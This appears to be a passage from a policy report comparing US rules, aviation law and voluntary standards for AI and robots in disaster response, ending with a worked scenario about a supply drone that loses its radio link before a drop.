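The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act. The closest federal rule for disaster agencies is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It binds federal agencies such as FEMA, but not the counties and states that run most responses or the companies that sell to them.

Under the memorandum, a use of AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must presume that AI is high-impact when it is used for safety-critical functions of emergency services, or for movements of robots, vehicles or aircraft that could seriously injure someone. The memorandum covers field robots more directly than Annex III, which mostly covers how emergency services sort calls and patients.

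Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt a set of minimum practices. They must test each high-impact system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and train its operators. They must also provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable. An agency that cannot meet these requirements has to stop using the system, but its chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical work. The second ground would be easy to invoke during a hurricane. Each agency also judges its own compliance, so a county official can't assume from the memorandum alone that a federal tool has passed a demanding test.

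Aviation rules apply more widely, because they also bind county fire services and private operators. Under Part 107 of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules, in force since 2016, most commercial drones may not fly beyond the pilot's sight without an individual waiver. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* points out that this is a significant limitation when a disaster area stretches for dozens of miles. The pilot must also be able to direct the aircraft, and may not drop anything in a way that creates an undue hazard to people or property. Public agencies can get permission in other ways, including emergency approvals that the FAA can grant within hours.

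A new rule, Part 108, would make it routine to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight. Harrison (2026) reports in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sent the final version for White House review on 10 July 2026. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the review was still under way in early December, with a deadline for the rule that month.

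Only the proposal's terms are public so far. Drones would stay at or below 400 feet and take off from pre-designated sites with controlled access, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*. Those terms suit a drone stationed on a firehouse roof better than one a crew launches from a field beside a flooded river. According to AirData, a drone software company, operators would also need a permit or certificate instead of a waiver for each flight, and responsibility would move from the individual pilot to the operating organisation.

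If the final rule keeps that second change, an agency would find it harder to blame a pilot who had no realistic chance to intervene, because the organisation chooses the software, the number of aircraft per person and how the aircraft behave when they lose their control link.

### Voluntary standards and a test for robots

Several standards deal with parts of the problem. None covers a whole AI system together with the people who supervise it.

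The United Nations bodies for telecommunications (ITU), weather (WMO) and the environment (UNEP) began joint work on AI for natural disaster management in 2020. They have mainly produced technical reports on data, modelling and communication, mostly for monitoring hazards and warning people. Developers can use the reports as guidance on good practice, but nobody is required to pass a test based on them.

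ASTM International publishes test methods for response robots, many of which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed with emergency responders. The National Fire Protection Association's NFPA 2400 standard covers public safety agencies' drone programmes. IEEE 7009, a standard from the engineers' association IEEE, covers fail-safe design for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems.

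| Document | Who would use it | What it asks of human control | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITU, WMO and UNEP reports | Developers of forecasts and warnings | No fixed level | Robots that act, and tests of supervisors |
| NIST and ASTM test methods | Robot makers and buyers | An operator usually controls the robot remotely during the test | Whether the operator would notice a wrong decision by software |
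| NFPA 2400 | Police, fire and rescue drone programmes | Qualified pilots and written procedures | A test for software that chooses its own actions |
| IEEE 7009 | Designers of autonomous systems | A way to bring the system to a safe state when it fails | Which state is safe at a particular disaster |

The 2018 standard NFPA 2400 sets minimum requirements for organising a drone programme, qualifying its crews and maintaining its aircraft. An agency can adopt it as policy, and a government can write it into law. An agency that follows the standard still has to decide how much a drone may do without human approval.

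The ASTM methods are the most concrete of these documents. One of them, E2855, measures how far a remotely operated robot can work when something blocks the direct path of its radio signal. In outline, the test works like this:

1. Testers lay out a course with a large obstruction, such as a row of shipping containers, and put targets at marked stations behind it.
2. The operator sits where they cannot see the robot and has only its normal controls and screen.
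3. The operator drives the robot to the first station, steers it through a set manoeuvre and reads the targets through its camera.
4. The robot goes on to the next station, and the operator repeats both tasks.
5. When the operator can no longer complete them, the testers record the last station where everything worked.

The result is a distance rather than a pass or fail. A fire service can use it to compare two robots, or decide not to buy one that stops working at the second station. Other methods in the series cover tasks such as climbing stairs and crossing gaps, which a robot repeats many times. Ten successes in a row are fairly good evidence of reliability, because a robot that succeeds only 80% of the time would manage ten in a row only about 11% of the time.

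The radio test measures where the operator loses control of the robot, but not whether the robot then stops, returns or drives on. A fire service could extend the test with little extra work by leaving the robot out of range for ten minutes and recording what it does. The service could also move an obstacle into the robot's return path, since that is what trapped one of Team CERBERUS's robots.

### Advice for agencies and aid organisations

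SAPEA compares the crisis tools now in use with the requirements for high-risk systems and finds gaps in every area it lists. Developers often do not reassess risks or monitor a tool after its release. Training data are frequently incomplete, biased or poorly documented. Outsiders cannot examine the workings of many models, and the documentation is often informal or secret. Most tools have had no conformity assessment. SAPEA also finds that developers and agencies do not consistently put a human in the loop or test the arrangement under stress.

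This is a useful list of questions for a buyer, but it names no tools and gives no counts, so it does not measure how common the problems are. It also compares crisis tools in general with rules that bind only high-risk ones, and a damage map with no conformity assessment may be legal.

SAPEA suggests a "Crisis AI Compliance Toolkit" with assessments designed for disaster work, audits after release, and tests in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. It also sets out nine policy options for discussion, with the disadvantages of each. The option most directly related to oversight would require national authorities or the EU's emergency coordination centre to authorise or certify tools before civil protection agencies use them, with independent audits of fairness, explainability and robustness. That would go further than the AI Act, under which providers of dispatch software assess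 themselves. SAPEA warns that this option could slow automation and require more trained staff.

Several other options would help the people who supervise these systems:

- Existing civil protection courses and exercises would teach staff how AI tools work and when to distrust them.
- Agencies would share benchmarks for particular tasks and report what had failed.
- Model contracts would set out who is liable when public bodies and companies work together.
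- Privacy assessments and data-sharing agreements for common tools would be ready before a disaster.

SAPEA also argues that people should set the decision rules before a crisis, such as the flood level that triggers an evacuation or the order in which groups receive aid. A model may estimate the flood level but should not set the trigger. SAPEA cites the trial of scientists and officials after the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, as an example of the legal risk when nobody separates an uncertain forecast from the decision based on it. An agency can follow this advice at little cost, whatever software it buys.

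EENA, the European association for emergency-call centres, states in *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* that the Act does not ban call-sorting systems but that centres will need to review some of their practices. A sensible first step would be to list every tool that processes call audio and note whether it only transcribes calls or also assesses their urgency, since the legal duties depend on that difference.

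Humanitarian guidance deals mainly with data. SAPEA describes a handbook from the International Committee of the Red Cross on obtaining consent in chaotic conditions and assessing a project's privacy risks. The UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, advises aid groups to limit access to data, store it securely and delete it when it is no longer needed. These policies matter most where the law is weak. For example, SAPEA notes that when a European company maps earthquake damage in Nepal, EU data protection law may not cover the people in the images.

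The broader humanitarian principle of "do no harm" is more relevant than data rules to physical risks, such as a drone dropping a crate on someone, but it is also much vaguer. Aid organisations take it to mean that they should try out unproven tools on people in crisis only with caution and, where possible, informed consent. They should also tell communities how they use AI and give them a way to object. OCHA warned in a 2014 report that people in conflict zones may be unable to tell a drone that brings aid from one that threatens them.

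To follow this advice, an agency must be able to judge a product, which a department with one employee usually cannot do. Jensen and colleagues therefore suggest a national clearinghouse for emergency management in the United States. It would evaluate products independently, much as the magazine *Consumer Reports* does for household goods, and provide buyers' guides, model contract language and deployment templates for agencies with little capacity. They also suggest free national training for emergency managers.

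A clearinghouse that evaluated 20 products a year would need 59 years to test the 1,179 that the researchers found, and companies would have changed most of them long before then. It would do better to start with products that affect dispatch, evacuation or moving machines, and to test what a small agency can't easily test on its own, such as how often users catch a wrong recommendation. It would also need access to the products, which vendors have no duty to submit. Large states could encourage vendors to submit them by buying only products with a published evaluation.

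### A drone that loses contact before a supply drop

Suppose a fire service sends a drone with medical kits to a village cut off by a flood. The commander has approved a drop on the school's sports field, but the radio link fails on the way. When the drone arrives, its camera shows that the field is under water. The software finds a dry car park 200 metres away, with a dozen people standing near it. May the drone drop the kits there?

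In the EU, the provider would first have to classify the software. It probably falls outside point 5(d) if it only steers the drone to a place the commander chose, but it comes close to setting priorities for dispatch if it decides which group of people receives medical aid first. The Commission's examples don't include a supply drone, so the provider would have to use its own judgement, and a cautious provider would treat the software as high-risk.

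Article 14 would then apply to a new system from 2 December 2027. While the drone is out of contact, nobody can monitor it, override its choice or stop it. The provider could argue that the commander exercised oversight before take-off by setting limits that the software cannot change. No court has decided such a case, but Recital 73 gives this argument some support. The argument would be fairly strong if the commander had approved the car park as a second drop site, and weak if only the software had considered it.

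Under EU aviation law, drones in the least regulated category may not drop anything, so an aid group or company would normally need an authorisation based on a risk assessment to drop supplies. But the EU's main aviation regulation generally excludes firefighting and search and rescue by public authorities and leaves them to national rules, so fire services in neighbouring countries could face different requirements for the same flight.

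In the United States, the federal AI memorandum would apply if FEMA flew the drone, but not if a county did. The county would need permission to fly beyond the pilot's sight, which would probably specify what the drone must do if the link failed. Even with permission, the drop must not create an undue hazard. A pilot who could not see the car park would have trouble showing that the drop was safe, especially if people had run towards the drone.

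The standards help with preparation but do not settle the question. A radio test shows the crew roughly where they may lose the link. NFPA 2400 calls for a qualified pilot and written procedures. A designer following IEEE 7009 would have to define a safe state for a loaded drone, which here is probably returning home with the kits. Under SAPEA's advice, people would decide in advance which group gets scarce supplies first.

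Under a plan that takes all of this into account, the commander approves the sports field and two alternatives before take-off. If the link fails, the drone may drop the kits at one of these sites within 15 minutes, provided its camera shows dry ground with nobody near the drop point. Otherwise it returns with its load. It may not choose a new site, and it stores the images its software used so that investigators can review them later.

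This rule is stricter than the one suggested earlier for flotation devices because most medical supplies can wait a little longer, while a swimmer may drown within minutes. If the flight takes 12 minutes each way and the crew needs 5 to look at the images and approve the car park, the kits arrive about half an hour late. That delay is acceptable for bandages, but not for adrenaline needed by someone in anaphylactic shock. In that case, the commander should approve a wider area before the drone leaves.
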